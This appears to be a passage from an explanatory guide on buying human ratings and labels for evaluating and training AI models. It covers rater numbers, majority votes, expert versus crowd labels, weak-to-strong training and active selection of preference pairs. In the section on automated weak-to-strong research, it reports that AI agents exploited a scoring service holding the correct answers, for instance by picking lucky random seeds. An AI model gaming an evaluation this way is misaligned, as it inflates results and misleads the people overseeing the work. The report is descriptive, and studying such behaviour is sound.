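Three ratings give a variance one fifth lower than a single rating, and ten give a slightly higher variance than one. Anything from two to five ratings comes within about 5% of the lowest variance, so the exact number matters little in that range. For a professional task that costs $270 to write and $90 to grade, the best K is 1.7 with the same variances, so one or two graders are enough. If the outputs come free from logs of user conversations, the best K is 1 again.

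A small pilot in which two people rate each output is enough to estimate both variances. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the rater variance, and the covariance between the two ratings estimates the item variance.

The formula leaves out the error that arises because some raters are harsher than others. A rater who scores 500 outputs is equally harsh on all of them, so the formula needs a third term, the variance in harshness divided by the number of different raters. If harshness has a standard deviation of 0.3 and ten people share the work equally, this term contributes a standard error of 0.095, nearly four times the 0.025 in the table. Adding more outputs or more ratings from the same ten people won't reduce it. When comparing two models, though, having the same person score both models' answers cancels most of it.

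### Ranking translation systems

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it is better to rate more items or to rate each item more than once, using machine translation. Three professional translators marked the errors in each translation of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. The researchers then simulated smaller studies from subsets of these ratings. They counted a pair of studies as stable if every significant difference between systems in one study pointed the same way in the other. Rating n documents once each was consistently more stable than rating n/2 documents twice each.

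Their agreement figures help explain this. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings match exactly. On a single document, two English–Chinese translators' rankings of the systems had an average tau of only 0.29. Over all the documents that both had rated, tau was 0.85, because most of their disagreement about individual translations averaged out.

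Riley and colleagues also roughly doubled stability for English–German, at no extra cost, by giving all the systems' translations of a document to the same rater instead of assigning them without any grouping. That fits the point about harshness, since a strict rater then marks down every system.

The study compared only one rating with two, used experts who knew the task well, and aimed only to rank systems. Reliably scoring a single translation is harder, because errors in its score can't average out across other translations. Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Yvette Graham and colleagues, which used crowd raters and concluded that this takes at least 15 ratings.

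### Simulations that favour more than ten raters

Google's advice appears to contradict this. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the buyer divides them well. Their post summarises simulations they published with two colleagues in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025).

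The simulations start from five sets of human labels on subjective questions, such as whether a comment is toxic. The simulator generates ratings from a large pool of people and responses from two models. Model A follows the same distribution as the people, and model B is A with added noise, so A is better by construction. Pandita and colleagues looked for the smallest number of human ratings needed to show that A is better at the usual 5% significance level, and for the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result with that many ratings.

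They scored the models in several ways. Accuracy measures whether a model's most common response matches the most common human label. Total variation measures how far the model's mix of responses is from the human mix, so a model scores better if it reproduces a 60/40 split in the human labels. The table gives results for a fairly large difference between the models (a noise setting of 0.3).

| Dataset | Majority label: total ratings | Majority label: raters per item | Spread of opinion: total ratings | Spread of opinion: raters per item |
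|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (social media comments) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES (safety of chatbot conversations) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code (offensiveness, 21 countries) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 (tweets, point of view) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 (tweets, job changes) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

On four of the five datasets, one or two raters per item were best for checking majority labels, similar to what Riley and colleagues found for rankings. The advice to use more than ten comes mainly from measures of the spread of opinion. Much of the conflict therefore disappears once the buyer decides whether to measure the majority label or the spread of opinion.

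You learn very little about how people divide on one output from a few ratings. If 60% of people would pass an answer, a panel of five will have a majority for "pass" only 68% of the time, and estimating the 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 raters. Collecting more ratings per output can also make it harder to compare models by majority label. In one set of simulations based on the Toxicity data, random noise changed many of model B's individual responses but rarely changed the most common of 100 responses, so B's majority was often right as well. Model A scored higher in 86% of runs with 2,500 items and one response each. With 25 items and 100 responses each, A scored higher in 41% of runs and tied or lost in the rest.

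Designs with large panels can cover very few items. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover about eight comments, and the cheapest JobsQ3 design covers one tweet. Eight items may be enough when model B's extra errors are random, but a real model might fail only on medical questions or only in Swahili, and eight prompts could easily miss that. For the spread of opinion, confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight raters per item, although much larger panels gave the strongest evidence that A was better. Pandita and colleagues haven't checked their results against new ratings because, they say, collecting them would exceed their lab's budget. For a buyer who needs to measure the spread of opinion, a few dozen raters on a few dozen varied outputs seems safer than 120 raters on eight.

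### Larger budgets when raters label many items

*Forest vs Tree* treats ratings as independent, as if each came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by resampling real raters, which preserves their habits. In the Toxicity data, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. Keeping those batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 for comparing majority labels and from 500 to 1,000 for a measure of the spread of opinion. For the spread measure, the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20.

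In DICES, 123 people each rated all 350 conversations. When the simulation tracked individuals, the best panel size for measuring the spread grew from 40 raters to 100, the largest size tested. Harshness may again explain part of this increase. If everyone rates everything, the only way to include more people is to add raters per item. A buyer with a large pool of raters could instead give each output to a different small group.

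The simple rule for majority labels held on Toxicity, where one rater per comment remained best. It failed on DICES, where the best design used 40 raters per conversation and 5,000 ratings, whether or not the simulation tracked raters. *Forest vs Tree* had found that one rater per conversation and 1,000 ratings worked best on the same dataset, so the best design also depends on how the simulator generates ratings.

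The 1,000-rating figure also assumes that the models differ a lot. When the follow-up reduced the share of noisy responses from 30% to 20%, measuring the spread on DICES took 2,500 ratings instead of 1,000, and 50,000 ratings weren't enough to separate the models by majority label. Homan, Korn and colleagues found similarly large requirements for numerical scores in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024). With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters for each, or 25,000 ratings, to compare models by their average distance from the mean human score. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to that score, adding items helped more than adding raters. A small change in an item's score often doesn't change which model is closer, so extra ratings per item have less noise to remove.

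### Other targets

Single ratings bias some statistics, and adding more outputs doesn't fix this. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) measured whether toxic comments on news sites attract toxic replies. When all of each comment's raters were used, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as replies to other comments. With one rater per comment, the ratio was 1.63. Rating errors put some harmless comments in the toxic group and some toxic ones in the harmless group, which makes the groups look more alike at any sample size.

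A yes-or-no decision can need fewer items than a precise estimate. *AltRA-Test* (2026) uses three ratings per item to test whether an AI judge can replace human raters. Across 20 datasets, judges that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100, although the underlying score kept shifting. A larger panel changed the result in six borderline cases, where a judge failed against three ratings per item but passed against ten by a very small margin.

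One person's rating is a poor estimate of a group's average view of an output. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compares human ratings with a language model's estimate of what a group would think. One person's rating has an expected squared error equal to the variance of opinion within the group, and averaging K ratings divides that error by K. The model's error comes mainly from bias, which asking it again doesn't remove. In the experiments, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five people. Neither is very accurate. If a group splits 60/40, an estimate that is off by 25 percentage points is about as accurate as the average of four raters. A buyer who needs much better accuracy has to pay for a larger panel.

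For training data, the older evidence favours labelling new items over labelling the same items again. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Christopher Lin and colleagues, who suggest that single labels on more examples are more useful than repeat labels, because variation between examples matters more than variation between raters. The experiment by Li and colleagues also favoured new items but didn't isolate the effect of repeat labels.

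### What a majority vote adds

Sometimes every output needs a correct label of its own, for instance when the labels will serve as gold labels or decide whether to block a response. If each rater is right with probability q and errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

The first term covers three correct ratings and the second covers two. If each rater is right 75% of the time, the sum is 84%. Five raters reach 90%, seven reach 93% and nine reach 95%. Two extra ratings add 9 percentage points when going from one rater to three, but only 2 points when going from seven to nine.

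*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding two raters to an odd number of independent raters makes the majority vote more accurate only if each rater is right at least half the time. Extra ratings therefore make the label less accurate on an output that fools most people. If each rater has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 35% of the time with three raters and 32% with five.

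### Shared errors

Real raters share many of their errors. They may find the same misleading web page or lack the same specialist knowledge. Suppose any two raters' errors on the same output have correlation r, and each error has variance s². The average of K ratings then has an error variance of s²(1 + (K − 1)r) / K. Independent ratings would need to number

K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

to be equally precise. As K grows, this approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.3, five raters are worth 2.3 independent ones, ten are worth 2.7, and no number of raters is worth more than 3.3.

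*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison from Google DeepMind, where crowd workers checked whether sentences written by an AI model were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, so paying for 5.5 times as many ratings removed about 22% of the mistakes. If the raters' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time. Some of the shortfall may have come from ties, which Jain and colleagues always counted as "Inaccurate", and from sentences with fewer ratings than average. But a gap of more than 9 points suggests that raters shared many of their errors.

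Differences in difficulty between outputs could produce a result like this even if raters never consult the same source. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on the easy 70% of outputs and 40% of the time on the hard 30%, which gives 75% overall. A majority vote of five raters is then right on 99% of the easy outputs and 32% of the hard ones, or 79% of all outputs, close to what Jain and colleagues observed. The error correlation in this example is 0.28, so the five raters are equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones. Nine raters do slightly worse than five, at 78%, and a huge panel would get only the easy outputs right, or 70%.

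A buyer can look for this problem by comparing majority votes with gold labels on a small sample. If the majority of five raters matches the gold labels hardly more often than the majority of three, money for more ratings per output would be better spent on raters with different knowledge or on helping raters find evidence.

### Buying repeats only after disagreement

A buyer can collect two ratings per output and pay for a third only when the first two differ, because a third vote can't change the majority if they agree. With independent raters who are right 75% of the time, the first two differ on 37.5% of outputs, so the average is 2.4 ratings per output instead of 3. The final labels are the same as with three ratings each, at 21% lower cost. Stopping a panel of five as soon as three people agree saves 25%, or 34% if raters are right 90% of the time. The drawback is delay, since the buyer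 has to wait for early ratings before ordering more.

Liao and colleagues went further by predicting which ratings would be redundant. Their model estimates the chance that a particular worker's answer will be in the minority and cancels high-risk assignments before the worker starts. They tested it on a professional platform's records of about 212,000 image-labelling tasks. The main predictors of a minority answer were ambiguous images, differences between workers and fatigue during a shift. With regular recalibration, the method cancelled 35% of repeat ratings and kept more than 99.9% of the original majority labels.

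Those labels are the majority's answers, so the 99.9% measures how well the cheaper process reproduces the full one, including its mistakes. The tasks were also about images, where people may agree more than they do about a chatbot's jokes. On a question of values, leaving out the people most likely to disagree would remove a consistent minority before anyone recorded its view.

In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) measured how quickly extra votes lose their value when raters label emotions in conversations. They hid one rater's label and predicted it from the others' labels. On IEMOCAP, one of their datasets, seeing one other vote reduced the prediction error by 0.583 nats (a unit of information), and a second vote reduced it by a further 0.221. On two other datasets, the second reduction was also between 30% and 40% of the first. They then tested rules for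 choosing which items got extra votes. On two datasets, the rules did better than distributing the extra votes evenly, but they did not on EmoWOZ, where extra votes had been least informative.

Disagreement is also an unreliable signal when raters share errors. On the hard outputs in the earlier example, the first two raters agree on the wrong answer 36% of the time, and in those cases the buyer doesn't ask for a third opinion. Including an occasional gold-labelled output can reveal such errors, but another vote from the same pool probably won't.

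Stopping when the first two raters agree also makes opinion look less divided than it is. If 75% of people would pass an output, collecting a third rating only when the first two differ gives an average pass share of 78%. A buyer who wants both cheap majority labels and an unbiased pass rate can use all the ratings for the labels and only the first rating of each output for the rate.

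## Is it better to buy many cheap labels or a few expert ones?

$10,000 buys either 25,000 crowd labels or 111 hour-long judgements by a professional. If both kinds of rater can do the task, the better choice depends on what the labels are for and whether errors in the cheap ones are random or consistently in one direction.

Suppose a buyer compares two equally good models. With 111 expert choices, the measured win rate has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. With 25,000 crowd choices, the standard error is 0.3 points. But if the crowd prefers long answers and one model writes longer ones, the measured win rate might settle at 55%, and more crowd labels won't correct this. That 5-point error is about as large as the experts' typical error, so crowd labels are the better purchase for this comparison unless their bias exceeds about 5 points. If the experts needed only six minutes per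 judgement, the threshold would fall to 1.5 points. A buyer can also combine the two, using a few expert labels to estimate the bias in many cheap ones.

In training, cheap labels have another possible advantage, because a model can become more accurate than the labels it learned from.

### Models that outperform their labels

Suppose a rater mislabels one answer in five at random. A model trained on these labels can't predict the mistakes. It can only learn what separates most passes from most fails, so its own verdicts may be right well over 80% of the time. If the rater instead fails every answer that contains a caveat, the model can easily learn that habit and will probably copy it.

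Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this effect at OpenAI, using a small language model in place of the rater. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those weak labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to show the best it could do. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

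PGR = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model).

If the small model is right 60% of the time and the large model is right 90% of the time after training on correct labels, the gap is 30 points. A large model that reaches 75% with weak labels recovers 15 of those points, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5.

The larger model nearly always did better than the model that labelled its training data. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. Burns and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had already learned most of what the tasks require, so the labels only needed to bring out that ability. But on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the task closest to buying oversight labels, weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

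Additional weak labels can even lower the larger model's accuracy. When the larger model was much more capable than the labeller, its accuracy on the reward-model data often rose at first, then fell before it had trained on every label once, because it began learning the labeller's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues reduced the problem by rewarding the larger model for confident predictions even when they contradicted the weak labels. With their smallest labeller and largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

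*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions mathematically. Its bounds on the student's error show that the main limits are the labeller's accuracy and calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right) and the training objective. It also advises against training for too long on weak labels.

Human raters may be harder to improve on than small models. Large language models are trained on text written by people, so they may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small model's. The same text contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, which may have made the abilities in the experiments unusually easy to bring out.

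### Automated research on weak labels

In a 2026 experiment at Anthropic, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter model to label preference pairs for a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

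One of the agents' methods trained only on the half of the weak labels that best fitted the larger model's internal representation of the examples. It reached 0.75, which suggests that discarding doubtful labels can help more than the loss of volume hurts. However, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service that held the correct answers, and a buyer without good labels would have no such service. The agents never saw the answers, but they could learn something about them from each score. Wen and colleagues report that the agents exploited this, for instance by repeatedly picking lucky random seeds.

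The gains also didn't carry over to a large production model. When Wen and colleagues adapted one of the best methods to Claude Sonnet 4.0, performance rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They tried only one simple way of getting the model's own preferences, so the method might still work with a better one. For now, it would be risky for a buyer to rely on clever training to make up for poor preference labels.

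### Three budgets, three answers

Mallen and Belrose asked how to divide a fixed budget between weak labels and good ones. They priced a good label at one unit and a weak label at a tenth of a unit. The good labels were the correct answers from standard datasets, and the weak ones came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small language model. They trained Llama-3 8B on the weak labels first and then on the good ones. The budget included the examples used to decide when to stop training.

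Averaged over five yes-or-no tasks, such as judging answers to science questions, the best division depended on the budget:

- Up to 64 units, it was best to buy only weak labels. They were right often enough to push the model in the right direction, and the buyer couldn't afford enough good labels to do the same.
- At 256 to 512 units, a mixture was best. The buyer could afford so many weak labels that further ones added little, so the rest of the money was better spent on good labels.
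- From 1,024 units, it was best to buy only good labels, because there were enough of them to train the model nearly as far as it would go.

The table gives their results for three of the tasks. Its dollar figures are based on an assumed price of $9 for a good label (six minutes of a $90-an-hour professional's time) and 90 cents for a weak one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Budget in units | Budget in dollars | Share of labels that are weak | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in each prompt |
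|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | $153 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| 65 | $585 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| 257 | $2,313 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| 1,025 | $9,225 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| 4,097 | $36,873 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

The shares are percentages of the labels bought, not of the money spent. A buyer with $2,313 who follows the table would buy about 1,217 weak labels for $1,095 and 135 good ones for $1,218, and could expect about 77% accuracy. Spending everything on 257 good labels would give at most 63%. That limit comes from a second set of results, in which weak labels cost half a unit. The best option at 257 units reached 63% there, and the options included buying only good labels, so that choice could not have done better.

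The advantage of mixing is much smaller if the buyer puts two labelled examples in each prompt. Good labels alone then reach 73%, compared with 77% for the mixture, though the result for good labels alone varied by about 10 points between runs. With this prompting, $585 of weak labels comes within 2 points of what $2,313 buys. A buyer who can't afford $9,225 might therefore do better to spend $585 on weak labels and save the rest of the budget for evaluation.

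At a budget of 1,025 units, the split between weak and good labels hardly matters. The best mixture reached 82%, and good labels alone reached 80%. Weak labels made up 30% of that mixture but only about 4% of its cost.

### Why larger models needed fewer good labels

Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, with models of different sizes. Even 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B had learned about the subjects, but 256 brought out most of what Llama-3 70B had learned. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted.

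Ten labels can show a model that the task is to say whether an answer is correct, though they can't teach it medicine or law. A model that has already learned the subject needs little more training, so weak labels may help it only within a very narrow range of budgets. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini is imperfect, however, because OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions and may have optimised its training service.

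These experiments used familiar classification tasks, for which a model's training text contains many similar examples. Judging whether a new program contains a subtle security hole may rely less on what the model already knows and require many more good labels. The benchmarks also contained too many errors to test whether a model could reach 99% accuracy, which a safety monitor might need. No people rated anything in the experiments. The weak labels came from a small model trained on 8,000 correct labels, which the budget left out. That is reasonable if the small model represents a crowd worker who already has some skill, but a buyer who trains a small model as a labeller has to pay for its training labels too.

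### Experts on borderline advertisements

In August 2025, Google reported a much stronger result for expert labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes training models to detect ads that break Google's rules, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, so a random sample would contain very few.

A language model first labels a large set of ads as clickbait or harmless. The system then clusters similar ads within each group. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a harmless one, the system finds the most similar pairs of ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it prioritizes those that cover more of the overall range of ads. Some of the expert labels test the model, and the rest train it before the next round.

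Krause and Chang compared this with training on about 100,000 crowd labels. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with experts on an easier and a harder task.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled examples for training | about 400 | about 250 |
| Expert-labelled examples for evaluation | about 250 | about 150 |
| Kappa between experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Kappa between crowd and experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
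| 1.8-billion-parameter model: crowd labels → expert labels | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model: crowd labels → expert labels | 0.36 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.38 |

The larger model improved greatly on both tasks, but the smaller one didn't benefit. This fits Mallen and Belrose's finding that small models gain less from a few good labels, though the smaller model did badly with either kind of label. It still did no worse with a few hundred expert labels than with 100,000 crowd labels.

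The saving can be large even at expert rates. Two experts rated each example, so the easier task took about 1,300 expert ratings. If a rating takes two minutes, the expert ratings cost $3,900 at $90 an hour, while 100,000 crowd ratings cost $40,000 at $12 an hour. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no scores. In the experiments shown here, the reduction was between 250-fold and 400-fold.

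The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from expertise. The expert set consisted of borderline ads, and about 40% of them broke the rules, compared with about 5% in the crowd set. Crowd labels on the same borderline ads might have produced some of the gain. The evaluation examples also came from the borderline ads, which may have favoured the models trained on similar ones. Krause and Chang say that, in their experience, experts need a kappa above 0.8 to beat crowd labels reliably. The harder task improved with a kappa of 0.78, so the threshold is approximate, but it is hard to meet on any task where experts often disagree.

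### 3,800 human labels against 24,774 AI labels

An AI judge can now supply cheap labels that are as good as a crowd worker's. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six Prolific crowd workers supplied 3,800 training labels for $316. GPT-5.2 labelled the same comments for about $4 and a larger set of 24,774 for $28, about a tenth of what the human labels cost.

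Hakimi and colleagues tested the classifiers on comments that several people had labelled. The scores below are macro-F1, which weights performance on hostile and other comments equally and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Classifier | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 AI labels | 24,774 AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
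| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

Three of the four classifiers did better with the larger set of AI labels than with the human labels. For gbert-base and xlm-r-base, the gain came from having more labels, since the same number of AI labels did about as well as the human ones. For ModernGBERT, most of the gain came from replacing the human labels with AI ones. For german-bert, extra AI labels made the classifier worse.

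This doesn't show that AI labels beat expert labels. Only one crowd worker labelled each training comment, and the pay for the main round covered about ten seconds of work per rating. When a specialist relabelled 120 of the test comments, her kappa with individual crowd workers averaged 0.65, well above the workers' average of 0.47 with one another. Labels from the specialist might therefore have trained a better classifier, but Hakimi and colleagues didn't test that.

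The wording of the task also affected label quality. When asked for a single verdict, GPT-5.2 labeled 30% of the comments hostile. When asked first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed these groups negatively, it labeled 22% hostile, about the same share as in the human test labels. With 3,800 labels, the two-question version raised macro-F1 by 0.018 to 0.050 at almost no cost.

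GPT-5.2 still flagged comments about border control 49 percentage points more often than the human raters did. Classifiers trained on its labels also made 11% to 30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A company that sends only low-confidence cases to human moderators would therefore miss more of these classifiers' errors.

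### When quality beats quantity

*Weaker Than You Think* (2023), a critical study of methods for learning from weak labels, strongly supports the general claim that quality beats quantity. Many of these methods use a small set of good labels to choose their settings. The study found that training a model directly on those good labels worked better than the specialised methods in almost all cases. A fair comparison therefore has to give both approaches the same good labels. When the weak-label methods could also train on the good labels, they barely beat the simple recipe, later used by Mallen and Belrose, of training on weak labels and then on good ones.

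More recent evidence points the other way. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stronger Than You Think* that earlier benchmarks were too simple, so they chose tasks with many categories, rare categories or a need for specialist knowledge, and wrote rules to label examples automatically. In many settings, training required more than 1,000 individually labelled examples to match the rules. One likely reason is that rules can find more examples of rare categories. If a category makes up 1% of the data, 200 random examples will contain about two of it, while a good rule can find hundreds. But writing rules that need specialist knowledge also takes expert time. At six minutes each, 1,000 expert labels take 100 hours, so rules save money only if the expert can write and test them faster.

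Expert labels are better when the model already has most of the relevant knowledge, when a few hundred examples can cover the task, and when cheap labellers share a mistake that the model could learn. The experts also have to agree with one another, or their labels will be noisy despite the higher price. Cheap labels are better when the budget would buy too few expert labels to train the model at all, when the task has many rare cases, or when the cheap labeller is about as accurate as the person it would replace.

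A small pilot can show which of these situations a buyer is in. The buyer has an expert and the cheap labeller label the same 200 outputs, and sets half aside for testing. Training on 50 of the remaining expert labels, and then on all 100, shows whether more expert labels would still help. Adding a batch of cheap labels shows whether volume would help more. The buyer should also read the outputs that the cheap labeller got wrong. If the mistakes are scattered, a larger batch may still train a good model. If most of them concern one topic, as with GPT-5.2 and border control, the expert's remaining hours should go to that topic.

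## Which outputs should be sent to raters?

Active selection means choosing outputs by how much the model is likely to learn from their labels. A buyer who sends an expert's remaining hours to the topic that cheap raters get wrong is already doing this, as Google was when it gave its experts borderline ads. The possible savings are large because a model can produce far more comparisons than anyone will pay to label. Sixteen answers to one prompt form 120 pairs, which would cost $48 to label at 40 cents each. Most buyers will label only one of those pairs, so they need a way to choose it.

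### The selection loop

Most methods repeat the same five steps:

1. Generate several answers to each prompt.
2. Score each possible pair by how much a label on it should improve the model.
3. Send the highest-scoring pairs to raters.
4. Retrain the model on all the labels collected so far.
5. Return to step 1 with new prompts and the updated model.

Raters take time to respond, so the loop usually runs in batches. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) uses 50 labels between updates, and *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses 64. A reward model has no basis for its scores until it has been trained on some labels, so the first batch can be chosen at random.

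The methods differ mainly in step 2. Some favour pairs that seem nearly tied, and others favour pairs in which one answer seems much better.

### Why near-ties look informative

Suppose raters pick answer A with probability p, and the reward model predicts this correctly. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a share p of the labels then push the estimated gap between the two answers up by 1 − p, and the rest push it down by p. The average squared push is

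p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Statisticians call this quantity the Fisher information. With n labels on the pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is 1 / √(n × p(1 − p)).

| Share of raters who pick A | Information per label | Standard error after 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.01 |

A label on a pair that splits raters evenly carries about 2.8 times as much information as a label on a pair that splits them 90/10. The advantage per dollar is smaller if raters take longer to judge evenly split pairs, and it disappears if they take 2.8 times as long.

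A reward model also has to learn about answers that nobody has labelled. If z is the difference between the vectors that represent two answers, the information in a label is p(1 − p)zzᵀ, which is close to zero when the answers are almost the same. Asghari and colleagues give an example in which a user asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Raters might well split evenly between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but their choice would teach the model almost nothing. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral" would show which sentiment raters think the comment expresses.

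A prediction of 50% can therefore mean that the answers are equally good or that the reward model hasn't learned which is better. Asghari and colleagues separate these cases with an ensemble, a set of 100 small networks that each predict the raters' choice. If all the networks predict 50%, the variance of their predictions is zero. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. Their method sends raters the pair with the highest variance.

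### Why clear gaps can train better

The formula accounts for the randomness of a close choice but not for the extra mistakes raters make when two answers are hard to tell apart. Suppose tired raters give the opposite of their real preference 30% of the time on near-ties and 5% on clear pairs. The information per label falls from 0.25 to 0.04 on a 50/50 pair and from 0.09 to 0.05 on a 90/10 pair, so the 90/10 pair becomes slightly more informative.

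Near-ties also take many labels to settle. A pair that splits raters 55/45 needs about 400 labels for the estimated gap to be two standard errors from zero, while a 90/10 pair needs about nine. Knowing which of two almost equally good answers is better also does little to improve a chatbot.

Experiments with direct preference optimisation (DPO) mostly favour pairs in which one answer is clearly better than the other. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divided UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs scored by language models, into three groups by the difference between the two answers' scores, and trained LLaMA-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each group. The smaller the difference, the worse the trained model did on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers. One likely reason is that when the two answers are nearly identical, DPO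 can lower the probability of both.

Pang and colleagues got better results by using DPO on the clear pairs and then training the model to imitate the preferred answer in each near-tie. Imitation makes the label less important, because if two answers are about equally good, imitating the wrong one does little harm.

A very large gap isn't necessarily best, however. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports an experiment with 200 answers per prompt. Pairing an answer two standard deviations above the average reward with one equally far below it usually worked better than other combinations, including the best answer with the worst. In *AIR* (2025), training on pairs that scored 9 and 7 worked better than training on pairs that scored 3 and 1, although the gap was the same. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise concludes that the quality of the preferred answer matters more than the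 size of the gap.

These results may partly reflect errors by AI judges. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) also found that sets of 5,000 pairs with larger score gaps were better for training, and suggests that an occasional scoring mistake is less likely to reverse the order of a clear pair. Human raters may make different mistakes. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds that a pair's value depends on the model and the training method, so a rule that works for DPO may not suit a reward model.

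### Labelling until the winner is clear

Zhao and Jun combine closeness with uncertainty. For each pair, they calculate a confidence interval for the gap between the two rewards. If the whole interval is above or below zero, the better answer is already clear, and further labels on that pair are unnecessary. Otherwise, they measure how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero:

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − size of the estimated gap.

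An invented example shows how this differs from simpler rules.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 to 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |

Zhao and Jun's rule selects B for labeling. Choosing the widest interval would select A, although its winner is clear, and choosing the closest pair would select C, where the gap is small whichever answer wins.

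They prove that the rule can save many labels in a simplified case. Take 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Spreading labels almost evenly takes a number proportional to 100 / 0.1², or 10,000. Their rule takes a number proportional to 100 + 1 / 0.1², or 200, because it stops labelling the easy pairs early. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the two rules scale, not actual label counts.

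Zhao and Jun also designed a more elaborate algorithm that plans each batch as a statistical experiment. The buyer chooses the probability, such as 95%, that it identifies the better answer in every pair. Its guarantee is instance-dependent, meaning that the number of labels depends on how close the pairs in a particular dataset are, not only on the worst case. The main term in that number is within a constant factor of the fewest labels any equally reliable method could use, and the constant depends on the largest gap. However, the proof assumes that a weighted sum of the features describes raters' preferences exactly and that no pair is an exact tie.

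They tested the simpler rule on human choices from Anthropic HH, a public dataset about the helpfulness and harmlessness of chatbot answers. The reward model was a weighted sum of features from a small Gemma 2 model, which they left unchanged. They compared the rule with random selection, closest-pair selection and three other methods, averaging the results over 50 runs. The reward model predicted held-out human choices more accurately with their rule than with any of the other five methods. Closest-pair selection improved slowly at first but eventually came close. They don't report the percentage of labels saved.

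The reward models trained with this rule were also better at picking the best of eight answers to a new prompt, as scored by two larger reward models. Their advantage over some alternatives was small, and some confidence intervals included zero.

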